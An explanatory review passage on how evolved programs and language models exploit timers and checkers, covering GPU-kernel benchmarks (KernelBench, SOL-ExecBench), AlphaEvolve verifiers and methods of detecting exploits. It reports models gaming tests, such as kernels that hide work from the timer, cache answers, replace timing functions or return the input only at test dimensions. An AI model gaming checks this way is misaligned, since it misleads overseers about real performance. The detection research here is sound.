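AlphaTensor had little opportunity to exploit the way its candidates were evaluated. Each candidate was a list of coefficients from a small set, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2, so it could not affect the timer. The rules of the game guaranteed correct answers in exact arithmetic, so there were no test inputs to fit. Searches that edit programs directly can produce code that interferes with the timer or gives correct answers only on the test inputs.

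### Evolving GPU instructions

*GEVO* (2020) introduced an evolutionary algorithm that edits the low-level instructions of GPU kernels. The user supplies a fitness function, usually run time, and the tests that a kernel has to pass. Mutations copy, delete, move, replace or swap instructions, or change the values that instructions use.

Liou, Awan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Power of Evolutionary Computation for GPU Code Optimization*, applied GEVO to the scientific programs ADEPT, which aligns gene sequences, and SIMCoV, which simulates the spread of coronavirus in a lung. On an Nvidia P100, GEVO made an early version of ADEPT about 30 times faster, roughly as fast as a version an expert had tuned by hand. It also improved the expert's version by 28.9 per cent and SIMCoV by 29 per cent.

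Liou and colleagues tested how much of the improvement depended on the chip by moving programs evolved on the P100 to a newer V100. The early version of ADEPT achieved 99 per cent of the gain of a version evolved on the V100. For the expert's version, a few of the P100 edits would not run on the V100. The researchers also traced the most important edits back to the source code.

| Edit | Gain | On other chips or inputs |
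|---|---|---|
| Removing memory clearing that every thread repeated (early ADEPT) | More than 30-fold | Gain carries over almost fully |
| Exchanging data through shared memory instead of registers (expert's ADEPT) | 15% on the P100 | Similar gain on the V100 |
| Removing a synchronisation step (expert's ADEPT) | 4% on the V100 | No gain on the P100 |
| Adding a write to memory that the program never reads | 1% on the P100 | Not reported |
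| Removing a boundary check (SIMCoV) | 20% | Crashes on a larger simulated lung |

The largest gain came from removing badly written code, so it had little to do with the particular chip. The shared-memory edit depends more on how GPUs work. Registers are faster than shared memory, but one thread in each group of 32 could not use them, so the whole group had to run both branches.

That change took four separate mutations, and only one of them was harmless on its own. Each of the other three broke the program without one or more of the earlier ones. The harmless mutation appeared first, the next in generation 47, and the last two in generations 213 and 221. Evolution can therefore assemble a solution whose parts depend on one another, as long as some order of steps never breaks the program.

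The edit that removed a synchronisation step is the closest parallel to Thompson's circuit, because the program now relies on undocumented behaviour of the chip. Nvidia tells programmers in its guide to include this step on chips like the V100, because threads in a group can get out of sync. The program passed every test without it, including a final check on 4.6 million pairs of sequences. But Nvidia does not publish how the chip schedules threads, so Liou and colleagues could not establish when the omission is safe. Selection favoured the omission because it saved time, so evolution exploited the hardware here even though the timer was accurate and the answers were right.

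Removing the boundary check, by contrast, exploited a weakness in the test. SIMCoV needs the check to stop cells at the edge of the lung from reading memory outside the grid. These reads did no visible harm on the 100 × 100 grid used during evolution, but the program crashed on a 2,500 × 2,500 grid. Liou and colleagues then surrounded the grid with a border of zeros, which made it safe to omit the check and still left a gain of 14 per cent.

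### Language models as a source of variation

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, replaces random mutation with a language model that proposes changes to a program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a cycle in which the system gives the model earlier programs from a database, compiles and scores the model's new programs, and adds only the best correct ones to the database.

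According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve found better rules for dividing matrices into blocks in a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average. It also found redundant logic that could be removed from an arithmetic circuit for a TPU. The kernel result is specific to the hardware, because the best block size depends on the memory close to the arithmetic units. The circuit result is more general, since the simplified circuit computes the same Boolean function on any chip. The *Lectures* stress that nobody told AlphaEvolve any hardware details. But language models are usually trained on a good deal of text about GPU programming, so this is weaker evidence of discovery from timing alone than the same result from a random search would be.

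Such gains are hard to judge without an outside check. In 2025 Anne Ouyang and colleagues published KernelBench, a set of 250 short programs in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. For each one, a language model has to write a faster GPU kernel that gives the same output. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the benchmark in *KernelBench-Verified*, testing seven models on an H200 GPU. They kept each model's fastest correct kernel from five attempts at each problem and averaged the speed-ups. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed under the usual rules, but 0.88 times with a fairer comparison and additional tests.

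Most of the fall came from changing the PyTorch baseline. KernelBench had timed PyTorch with TF32 turned off, although users routinely turn it on with a single setting. A kernel could therefore look fast just by using the Tensor Cores. On chains of several operations, turning TF32 on in PyTorch reduced GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the additional tests reduced it only slightly further, to 0.85. The original speed-ups were measured accurately, but users could already get the same advantage by turning on TF32.

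Some gains survived the audit, including a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for GELU, another function used in neural networks. It ran 8.5 times as fast as PyTorch and passed all the additional tests. PyTorch had run the function as seven separate kernels, each reading from main memory and writing back to it. Fusing them into one kernel cut memory traffic about sevenfold, so everything else, including reading four numbers at once, accounts for a factor of only about 1.2. Most of the gain should therefore carry over to other GPUs. However, compilers can also fuse operations automatically, and Zhang and colleagues compared the kernels with PyTorch running without a compiler.

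GPT-5.5 also averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on chains of operations in BF16, where PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores by default. The average leaves out problems the model failed, and its success rate was 84.5 per cent instead of 99. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the speed of BF16 multiplication, which makes memory traffic a larger share of the total time. In one of their examples, the same fusing strategy ran at 0.21 times PyTorch's speed in TF32 and 1.70 times in BF16.

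The explanation is plausible, but it does not fit their own timings for that example. They timed the BF16 version at 0.55 milliseconds, and fusing could save at most 0.15 milliseconds of that, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. The explanation also does not show why the TF32 version was almost five times slower than PyTorch. The model wrote separate kernels for the two formats, so other differences between the kernels probably mattered.

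### Sleeping, deleting and returning nothing

Searches discovered the weaknesses of timers and checkers long before language models wrote kernels. Lehman and colleagues tell of three occasions when GenProg, the program-repair system, passed its tests without repairing anything:

- Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory asked it to repair a sorting program and tested whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.
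- In a project that limited each program's use of processor time, it produced programs that slept for ever. A sleeping program uses no processor time.
- In another, the score compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to that program and to all the others.

The empty list came from a fault in the score, as Sims's toppling creatures did, because even a perfectly reliable machine would have accepted it. The sleeping programs did too, if the rule really limited processor time, since the experimenters wanted to limit waiting. The deleted files came from a fault in the evaluation harness, which would have failed the program if its files had been protected. Selection had little to do with this last case, because once the files were gone, every program got a perfect score and the one that had deleted them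 had no advantage.

### Work that the timer misses

GPU timing is easier to get wrong than ordinary timing, because the main processor hands work to the GPU and carries on without waiting. The work goes into queues called streams, and KernelBench measured time only on the main stream. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes training a language model by reinforcement learning to write faster kernels. It reports that the model learned to put work on other streams, so the timer stopped while the GPU was still calculating. Waiting for every stream to finish before reading the time fixes this.

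Some kernels postponed the calculation by returning an object that looked like a result but held no numbers until the checker examined it, after the clock had stopped. Others did the calculation once during the correctness check, stored the answer, and returned the stored copy in every timed run.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, found all of these in programs from Nvidia's own kernel-writing agents, along with some that replaced the timing function itself. One case could easily have begun as a mistake, but a search that rewards speed will keep such an error whether or not it was accidental. GPUs can record a sequence of operations and replay it later with less overhead. In this submission, the calculation ran during the recording and left correct results in memory, but it was not included in the recording, so the timed replays did nothing.

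Other code can also leave correct answers in memory. *Kevin* (2025), another reinforcement-learning project, describes a fault in KernelBench's checker, which ran the PyTorch reference immediately before the kernel under test. The kernel could receive the same memory for its output, with the reference's correct answers still in it. A kernel that calculated only part of the output then passed, because the reference had already filled in the rest. Stoica's circuits had similarly benefited from charge that an earlier candidate left on the chip.

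In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that combined language models with evolutionary search, and claimed that its kernels ran many times faster than PyTorch's. Outside programmers ran some of the kernels and did not find the claimed gains. A memory fault in the evaluation had let kernels pass without doing all the work. Sakana acknowledged the fault and revised its claims. Later that year its researchers published robust-kbench, a stricter benchmark that, according to Zhang and colleagues, also uses language models to check the kernels.

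Lin and colleagues give the clearest figure for how often this happens. Their agents worked on 235 problems taken from recent AI models, and checks flagged 14.5 per cent of the submissions. Some flagged programs may not have been exploits, and the checks may have missed others that were. The agents worked in rounds, and each round could build on correct programs from the last. Removing flagged programs stops known tricks from spreading, but tricks that the checks miss can still spread, so Lin and colleagues have people review a program before it becomes a new baseline.

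### Kernels that fit the test inputs

Even a perfect timer gives a false result if the checker accepts wrong answers. KernelBench tested kernels mainly on random numbers between 0 and 1. ReLU leaves such numbers unchanged, and GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that simply returned its input. The measured speed-up was 374 times, which implied a run time far too short for the chip to have moved the data. The kernel returned its input only when the matrix had the exact dimensions used in the test, and ran a correct routine for any other size.

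Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate reward hacking. The check on the dimensions shows that the code was tailored to the test. But the audit only selected the fastest of five attempts. The shortcut itself came from the model's earlier training or from the prompt, which included the code that generated the inputs.

To catch such shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues repeated each test with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. The negative inputs exposed the most failures. On 14 per cent of the 250 problems, at least one of the seven models had written a kernel that passed the original test but failed a new one. Some of these failures were ordinary numerical errors, so the figure doesn't measure how often kernels exploited the test. Zhang and colleagues also report that an earlier audit by Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues in 2025, which used tests written by a language model, found correctness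 on the single-operation problems overstated by 31 per cent.

After these corrections, 453 kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Two language models read the code of each, and both flagged the same six. People then reviewed the six and judged four to be hacks, which is 0.9 per cent of the 453. The true share could be higher or lower. One of the models flagged eight more kernels. According to Zhang and colleagues, these contain incorrect algebra, but the errors happen to stay within the tolerance. Counting them would raise the share of wrong kernels to 2.6 per cent.

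However, one of the four "hacks" looks like a legitimate optimisation. The task was to compute the running product of up to 32,768 numbers. With inputs below 1, the product underflows to zero within about 150 steps. GPT-5.5's kernel first filled the output with zeros, then stopped as soon as the product reached zero, which made it 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues write that inputs larger than 1 would break the kernel, but it would still give correct results, only more slowly. It stops only when the product is exactly zero, and multiplying zero by any finite number gives zero. The claim that it is 4.3 times as fast in general is false, because the speedup depends on the inputs.

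Another of the four may be a mistake. In a task that averaged more than a billion random terms, the model's kernel paired each row with a number meant for a column. The average was almost the same either way, so the checker could not detect the error. Nothing in the published description suggests that the error was deliberate.

KernelBench also contained three problems whose correct output is always zero. GPT-5.5 detected this and wrote programs that returned zeros, with speed-ups of up to 235 times. These programs were correct, and Zhang and colleagues removed the three problems because they were badly chosen.

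### Gaps between the points

Similar weaknesses have appeared in mathematics, where AlphaEvolve is scored on the quality of a construction instead of run time. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used it on 67 problems and describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which it exploited flaws in their verifiers. One flaw arose because a program can test only a finite number of points, even for a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative. Another arose because a verifier relied on answers from a cheap and unreliable language model.

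A simple function shows how the first kind of gap arises. Suppose a verifier checks points spaced h apart, starting from zero. The function cos(2πx/h) equals 1 at every tested point and −1 halfway between them, so the verifier would accept it as positive everywhere. Testing more points helps only until the search finds a function that oscillates faster. A sound verifier also needs a limit on how quickly the function can change. If the function's slope never exceeds L in size and its value is at least Lh/2 at every tested point, it cannot become negative between them.

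Georgiev and colleagues conclude that such searches need carefully designed and robust verifiers. They also obtained proofs of some results, which therefore don't depend on the verifier. In a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve proposed a construction, a second AI system derived a proof and a formula for the set's size, and a third rewrote the proof so that a computer could check it. For harder versions of the problem, the researchers checked the proofs by hand.

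### Fitting the chip or fitting the test

When the task is to make a kernel fast on a given chip, fitting it to the chip's memory or Tensor Cores is deliberate use, but fitting it to the timer or the checker is exploitation because the gain disappears in real use. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) therefore puts each kernel into the software that runs language models for users. It measures how long the whole system takes to produce its first token and each later one, and checks whether the model's answers remain accurate. The timing program runs as a separate process so that the kernel cannot interfere with it.

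Whether an optimization counts as a hack still depends on the specification. GPT-5.5 made one kernel 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, partly by assuming the data would always have 64 channels. Both language models that judged the kernel classified this as a hack, but Zhang and colleagues overruled them because programmers routinely write GPU kernels for fixed sizes. In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, most problems come in about 16 sizes, so a kernel that works for only one size would fail.

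Lower precision is a harder case. Suppose a task specifies 32-bit numbers, and a kernel converts them to the 16-bit format FP16, calculates faster, and converts the result back. Lin and colleagues list this among the exploits they observed, but they allow it when the input and output use the specified formats and the result meets a tight tolerance, since some problems don't need all 32 bits.

Whether it is reasonable for a GPU kernel to gain speed by using lower precision depends on the purpose of the error tolerance. Zhang and colleagues accept an error of 0.001 plus 0.1 per cent of the correct value, because a kernel may add numbers in a different order from PyTorch. They estimate that this causes errors of up to 0.0006 in sums of a million terms. But rounding a correct result to FP16 changes it by at most 0.05 per cent, so a kernel that does this can also pass. The extra speed is real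 if the tolerance reflects the accuracy users need, but if it is meant only to allow for a different order of addition, the kernel has used it for another purpose.

The risk is greater when the error depends on the inputs. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculated variance by a well-known shortcut, subtracting the square of the average from the average of the squares. The shortcut needs only one pass through the data, but it loses accuracy when the two quantities are nearly equal. The error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs and reached 0.236 when those inputs were three times as large.

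A stricter tolerance would exclude some of these kernels, but it would also reject sound ones. When Zhang and colleagues reduced their tolerance to a tenth of its value, the share of single-operation problems that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99 to 83 per cent. The model's average speed-up rose from 0.90 to 1.25, because many of the rejected kernels were slow ones that summed long lists of numbers.

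## How exploitation is detected

Exploitation has three conditions: the property lies outside the specification, the evolved or learned system depends on it, and selection favoured that dependence. Reading the specification is enough to check the first. The other two need experiments, and an experiment that reveals a dependence does not usually show whether selection favoured it.

### Does performance depend on this substrate?

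If a solution scores lower in a transplant test, it may be adapted to its original chip, but the new chip may also be worse for every solution. To tell these apart, experimenters need to evolve another solution on the new chip and run both solutions on both chips. In this invented example, a perfect score is 1:

| | Score on chip A | Score on chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Solution evolved on A | 0.98 | 0.91 |
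| Solution evolved on B | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The solutions average 0.975 on the chips they evolved on and 0.905 on the other chip, a difference of 0.07. The solution that evolved on chip B does better there than on chip A, so chip B is not simply worse.

Suppose instead that the solution from B had scored 0.97 on A and 0.90 on B. The solution from A would still lose 0.07 when moved to B, but the home and away averages would both be 0.94, so there would be no home advantage. The loss would come from B being a worse chip.

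Biologists use the same design to find out whether organisms are adapted to the places where they live. Blanquart, Kaltz and colleagues (2013), in *A practical guide to measuring local adaptation*, treat each score as a sum. For chips, the sum would be

score = constant + quality of the solution + quality of the chip + a + remainder

where a is the home advantage, which counts only when a solution runs on its own chip. In the table, each solution and each chip appears once at home and once away. Their qualities therefore cancel when we subtract the away average from the home average, leaving a and whatever the remainder contributes.

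Differences in chip quality affect a comparison of one solution's scores on its home chip and on other chips, and differences in solution quality affect a comparison of several solutions on one chip. The full comparison cancels both. Blanquart and colleagues tested all three methods on simulated populations that were adapted to their sites, using eight populations per experiment. The full comparison detected the adaptation in 80 per cent of experiments. Comparing local with foreign populations at each site detected it in 68 per cent. Comparing each population's home and away scores detected it in only 9 per cent, because the simulated sites differed greatly in quality.

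The choice of method can also change the conclusion with real data. *Are local plants the best for ecosystem restoration?* reports contrasting results from three analyses of one transplant experiment. The analysis that compared local with foreign plants suggested no local adaptation, or even maladaptation.

Two chips are too few for a significance test. With two chips, the formula has four unknowns: the constant, the difference between the solutions, the difference between the chips, and a. It can fit any four scores exactly, so there is no way to estimate how large the remainder usually is. With P chips and one solution from each, there are P² scores and 2P unknowns, which leaves three scores to spare with three chips and eight with four.

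Measuring each of the four scores a hundred times would show how much a score varies from run to run, but not whether another pair of chips would give the same home advantage. Blanquart and colleagues therefore compare *a* with the unexplained variation between combinations of population and site, instead of the variation between individuals. *Co-evolution in a landrace meta-population*, a study of barley and its pathogens, applies the test this way.

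Thompson nearly used the two-by-two design when he moved his tone circuits to another region of the chip, evolved them further there and moved them back. The best circuit for each region had lower fitness in the other. But the two populations weren't independent, because the later one descended from the earlier one, and he tested only one pair of regions.

A circuit can work best on the chip where it evolved without exploiting that chip, because its dependence on the chip may be a by-product of having evolved there. Testing a conventional design on the same chips gives some idea of how much fragility is normal. The oscillator that Whitley and colleagues evolved was clearly more fragile than their hand-designed one, but this comparison cannot show whether the fragility had ever raised its score.

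Transplants also fail to detect exploitation of any property that all the test substrates share. If someone had moved Sims's twitching swimmers to another computer, the simulator would have made the same integration errors there, and the swimmers would have kept their speed. Running them in a physics engine with a different integration method would have been a better test.

### Which property matters?

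To find which property of the hardware or simulator a solution depends on, experimenters can change one property at a time. They can vary the temperature or supply voltage on a chip, and the time step, numerical precision or arithmetic library in software.

The time step is especially informative because its effect should follow a pattern. As the step gets shorter, a sound simulation approaches the exact solution of its equations. A real ability therefore keeps its score, while an advantage that comes from integration errors fades. The frictionless spring from the discussion of Euler's method shows how quickly this can happen. With ω = 10, its energy after ten simulated seconds should equal its initial energy, but the simulator gives:

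| Time step (seconds) | Final energy ÷ initial energy |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21,000 |
| 0.005 | 150 |
| 0.0025 | 12 |
| 0.00125 | 3.5 |

Collisions make exploitation of a simulator harder to detect, because a tiny change in the time step can send a body along a quite different path. Experimenters then have to compare averages over many trials.

Changing one property at a time also misses failures that only combinations cause. A circuit may tolerate either heat or a low supply voltage alone but fail under both. Testing every combination of k properties at two settings each takes 2ᵏ tests, which is 32 for five properties and 1,024 for ten.

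Tests can also miss rare failures. If a solution passes n independent tests without failing, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Jakobi's robot made the correct turn in all 60 trials, so it might still fail up to 5 per cent of the time. For the gene-sequence program that Liou and colleagues checked on 4.6 million pairs, the upper limit is about one failure in 1.5 million. The formula applies only to conditions like those of the test, so it does not cover a chip that schedules its threads differently.

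Experimenters can also clamp or remove parts of the solution to see which ones matter. Thompson's clamping program missed several cells because their individual effects were too small to measure. Suppose a test can detect a loss of 1 per cent, and eight parts each contribute 0.3 per cent. Each part looks useless when tested alone, but removing all eight causes a loss of 2.4 per cent. If the program compares each new version with the intact circuit, and not just with the previous version, it will at least detect the accumulated loss. Redundant parts cause a similar problem, because if two parts do the same job, removing only one has no effect.

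Clamping a cell stops its normal activity, but it may also alter the voltage or timing of neighbouring cells. If this side effect causes a large loss of performance, the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the clamped cell was doing something useful.

Observing a circuit can change it. A voltage probe adds a little capacitance to the wire it touches, which slows the wire's response. Adding 10 picofarads to a wire that receives its signal through 1,000 ohms slows it by about 10 nanoseconds, at least twice the delay of a cell on Thompson's chip. Observing a signal inside a chip often requires routing it to an outside pin, and the extra wiring can also disturb the circuit. Measuring the chip's power consumption, or picking up its electromagnetic emissions with a tuned radio receiver, gives less detail but doesn't require connecting anything to the internal wires.

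Experimenters can check whether a probe disturbs an evolved circuit by scoring the circuit with the probe attached. If the score changes, the reading describes a circuit that no longer works as the original did. They should also score the circuit with every instrument disconnected. The NOT gate that Bird and Layzell mention would have failed the second test, because it worked only with the oscilloscope connected.

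### How did the dependence arise?

Evidence about selection has to come from the search itself. If the experimenters saved every generation, they can compare the first candidate that showed the ability with its parent. In the ancestry of the tone circuit, these two circuits had identical logic diagrams, but only one responded to frequency. The mechanism may also be easier to understand in the first candidate, before later generations have refined it.

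A mutation can spread without being useful, either by luck or because the same genome contained a useful mutation. Experimenters can test for this by adding only that mutation to the parent, then measuring the parent several times with and without it.

Long survival is further evidence, because mutation gradually destroys whatever selection does not protect. Thompson's algorithm flipped an average of 2.7 bits out of 1,800, so each bit had a 0.15 per cent chance of changing. Suppose a dependence needs ten particular bits. In a lineage that mutates every generation, the chance that none of the ten changes is about 22 per cent over 100 generations and about one in three million over 1,000. (The odds were less extreme in Thompson's experiment, because his algorithm copied the best circuit unchanged into each new generation.)

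If the dependence survives against such odds, losing it must have lowered the score. Acquiring it may not have raised the score, though, because the rest of the circuit could have adapted to a harmless quirk and come to need it later.

Diversity in the final population helps show whether a high score required depending on a particular property of the hardware or simulator. If some members score just as well without depending on that property, the dependence was not required. If all the best members depend on it, they are weaker evidence that it was required than the same number of unrelated members would be, because they are usually close relatives and may have inherited the dependence from a single ancestor.

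A more direct test is to repeat the search with the suspected property randomised. Jakobi used randomisation to make controllers robust, but it can also help show what selection relied on. Experimenters can run the search several times with the property fixed and several times with it randomised, then test all the resulting solutions with the property at its original value. If the solutions found with the property fixed score higher, relying on it probably helped them.

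If both groups score equally well, the best solutions did not need the property, though it may still have helped the search get started. For example, when Garvie and colleagues evolved robot controllers, randomising which half of the chip was used made the search longer, but the controllers were about as good. The search may have taken longer simply because varying conditions make candidates harder to compare. Experimenters should therefore let both searches run until their scores stop improving.

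Zhang and colleagues retested the four GPU kernels they judged to be hacks. They removed the test inputs and the problem's configuration from the prompt and had the language models write the kernels again. None of the hacks still worked. This suggests that the models had used the removed information, but there were only four cases, and rerunning the original prompt might also have produced kernels without hacks.

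### Is the score physically possible?

Some scores are suspect because no real system could achieve them. In a simulation, a creature's energy can increase only if its joints do work or something outside it supplies energy. If nothing outside does, then

E_end − E_start = W − L

where W is the work its joints do and L is the energy it loses to friction and drag. If the program records these quantities, a surplus on the left reveals an error even when nobody knows where the error is. Every simulator makes small errors, so the surplus matters only if it is a substantial part of the energy the behaviour uses. In Sims's fast swimmers it presumably was.

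A momentum check can reveal exploits that an energy check misses. When OpenAI's agents surfed on boxes, a program could have counted the force that moved them as the agents' own work, and the energy would have balanced. A momentum check would have revealed the fault, because the agent and the box gained momentum that no outside object had lost.

For a program on a processor, the usual check is a minimum running time:

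T_min = the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 1.37 × 10¹¹, operations, because each of the 4,096² numbers in the answer needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. A processor with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second needs at least 0.137 milliseconds to do them. If the three matrices hold 16-bit numbers, they occupy about 100 megabytes, which takes only 0.021 milliseconds to move at 4.8 terabytes a second, so the arithmetic sets the minimum time.

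A reported time of 0.02 milliseconds would mean that the processor had worked at almost seven times its peak rate. A better algorithm could not explain this. Strassen's method, applied repeatedly to smaller blocks, cuts the operations by about 60 per cent at most, and the remaining operations would still take 0.054 milliseconds. The likely explanation is a fault in the timer, the checker or the kernel.

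Lin and colleagues calculate the limit automatically with a tool called SOLAR, which counts the operations and bytes that a PyTorch program needs. If a kernel beats the limit, they review both the kernel and the limit, because either could be wrong. SOLAR uses only the sizes of the inputs, not their values, so GPT-5.5's running-product kernel, which stopped when the product reached zero, could beat the limit without cheating. The peak rate must also match the number format and the clock speed, so Lin and colleagues lock the processor's clock during timing.

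This test misses any cheat that keeps the measured runtime above the limit, and runtimes are often far above it. Lin and colleagues found that a kernel could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum time. If cheating made such a kernel appear another five times faster, the test would not detect it.

### Automatic checks and their error rates

Benchmarks for GPU kernels now run many checks automatically. Lin and colleagues' harness gives a kernel fresh copies of its inputs at new memory addresses before every timed run, so the kernel cannot use an old input's address to look up a stored answer. It also counts the program's threads to find hidden work, and checks that nothing has replaced the timing functions. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors, gives credit for speed only if it detects the submitted kernel running on the processor.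 This stops a program from getting credit for work done by an existing library.

Such checks work best against tricks that somebody has already seen. It is also hard to tell how well they work. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5 per cent of submissions, but calculating a detection rate or a false-alarm rate would require knowing which submissions really involved cheating.

Other checks change the test inputs. Which changes are fair depends on the specification. Zhang and colleagues change the values but keep the sizes, because they accept kernels written for one size. Tests that changed only the sizes would have missed GPT-5.5's fake ReLU kernel, which cheated only at the original size. But a fixed set of changes is predictable, and a search that gets feedback on which hidden tests it failed can fit those too. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a language model read each kernel, identify its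 assumptions and write inputs that break them.

The checker also needs testing. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) points out that KernelBench accepts errors of up to 0.0001 in 32-bit problems. In one of its problems, the largest correct output is about 0.000004, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. Language models produced such kernels in ordinary sampling, without any search for speed. Experimenters can find such faults before the search starts by giving the checker programs they know are wrong.

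*EvilGenie* (2025) is one of two studies that have measured how well automatic detectors work on coding agents. It compares several methods, including language models that judge an agent's work and extra tests that the agent never sees. It found the judges highly effective. The hidden tests flagged honest programs that failed a single case and passed some programs that had not really solved the problem. People reviewed the flagged programs, so the study could count false alarms. But it assumed that every program the judge considered legitimate was honest, so it could not measure how many cheats the judge missed.

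*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) reports much weaker results. Its dataset contains 517 records of coding sessions, 268 with a hack and 249 without. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 63 per cent when it compared sessions in groups and 45 per cent when it judged them one at a time.

The paper describes the 63 per cent as the share of hacks that the model found, but its "detection rate" is actually a measure called macro F1. For each class of session, hacked or honest, let p be the share of the model's labels for that class that are correct, and r the share of that class that the model finds. Then

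F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

and macro F1 is the average over the two classes. A high score requires the model to find hacks without accusing many honest programs, but the score does not reveal how often it does either. If the model judged the whole collection one session at a time, tossing a coin would have scored about 50 per cent, so 45 is a very poor result.

The sessions may be harder than real ones, because Deshpande and colleagues instructed a language model to write them with subtle hacks. Newer models may also do better than GPT-5.2. Both studies concern tricks in software, so their results are a poor guide to how well an automatic detector would find a circuit's dependence on stray capacitance.

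Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when exploits are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 kernels contain exploits, and a detector flags 90 per cent of those kernels and 5 per cent of the rest. It will flag 90 kernels with exploits and 495 without, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms will be correct. Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms but misses exploits that only one of them catches. Zhang and colleagues required two language models to agree, and human reviewers still cleared two of the six kernels that both had flagged.

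## What a test score of a learned system shows

Since detectors miss some exploits and raise false alarms about others, people often have to decide how far to trust a score when nobody has found anything wrong with it. The argument for caution runs as follows:

1. A score comes from one combination of a solution, the software and hardware that run it, and a test.
2. Selection favours whatever raises the score in that combination.
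3. People may use the solution in a different combination.
4. The score therefore need not carry over.

A test score comes from a particular combination of a learned system and the conditions it was tested under. Thompson's circuit got its score in one corner of one chip, and Sims's creatures got theirs in one simulator. A language model's score depends on its parameters, the inference engine, the number format, the type of GPU, the prompt format and the questions. Readers often can't tell what the combination was. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) counted 200 inference engines and found that the 35,000 machine-learning papers it examined rarely named the engine used.

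Evolution selects directly on test scores. This selection is much weaker for language models, because developers usually train on other data and run the benchmark afterwards, but they do select on the benchmark if they use it to choose between versions of a model. If ten versions are equally good, and rounding and chance move each score by a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

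A second run will usually remove a lucky advantage. But if the set-up always rounds in the same way, a second run reproduces the lucky score exactly, and only a run on a different set-up can show that it was luck. A version chosen because of such a score would barely meet the definition of exploitation. The effect would stay small, because a single choice among ten versions cannot build on earlier lucky effects as thousands of generations can.

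Learned systems also differ in how much their hardware and software change between testing and use. A circuit that stays on its own chip at a steady temperature is used under the conditions in which it was tested, but a robot controller evolved in simulation has to work outside the simulator to be useful. The conditions for language models keep changing as providers update their inference engines and adopt lower-precision number formats.

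This conclusion does not predict how much of a score will be lost. Thompson's best circuit lost 7 per cent of its fitness in a new corner of the chip, the oscillator that Whitley and colleagues evolved did not oscillate on two other chips, and Jakobi's robot made every turn correctly. Several groups have now measured how much language models' scores change.

### Precision, batch size and type of GPU

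In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks. They ran each model on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of GPU type (Nvidia's L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32 questions). The models used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so in exact arithmetic all 12 set-ups would have produced the same answers. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points, for two sets of mathematics problems.

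| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, 32-bit | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The largest figure, a standard deviation of 9.15 points, comes from AIME'24, which has only 30 problems. Each answer is worth 3.3 points, so the deviation amounts to fewer than three answers. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point.

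The variation starts where two tokens are almost equally probable. In one of the paper's examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run on the same question, "have" was slightly more probable, at 46.65 per cent against 46.64. Once the model has written a different word, the rest of the answer can differ too. The two DeepSeek models reason at length before they answer, which gives them more opportunities to diverge. In BF16, over 90 per cent of the first model's MATH500 answers diverged somewhere, compared with 2.2 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Since its accuracy changed so little, most of the answers that diverged must have reached the same result, or the gains and losses must have cancelled out.

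Yuan and colleagues also let the models draw tokens at random and averaged repeated runs. For the first DeepSeek model on AIME'24, the standard deviation across six set-ups in BF16 was 1.7 points when each score averaged 16 runs and 0.4 points when it averaged 64. In 32-bit arithmetic the figures were 1.2 and 0.7, so chance in drawing the tokens probably accounts for much of the spread in BF16, though Yuan and colleagues attribute it largely to limited precision.

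Batch size can change without the user doing anything, because a server groups requests from different people. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes asking a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, using greedy decoding. The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers substituted kernels that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

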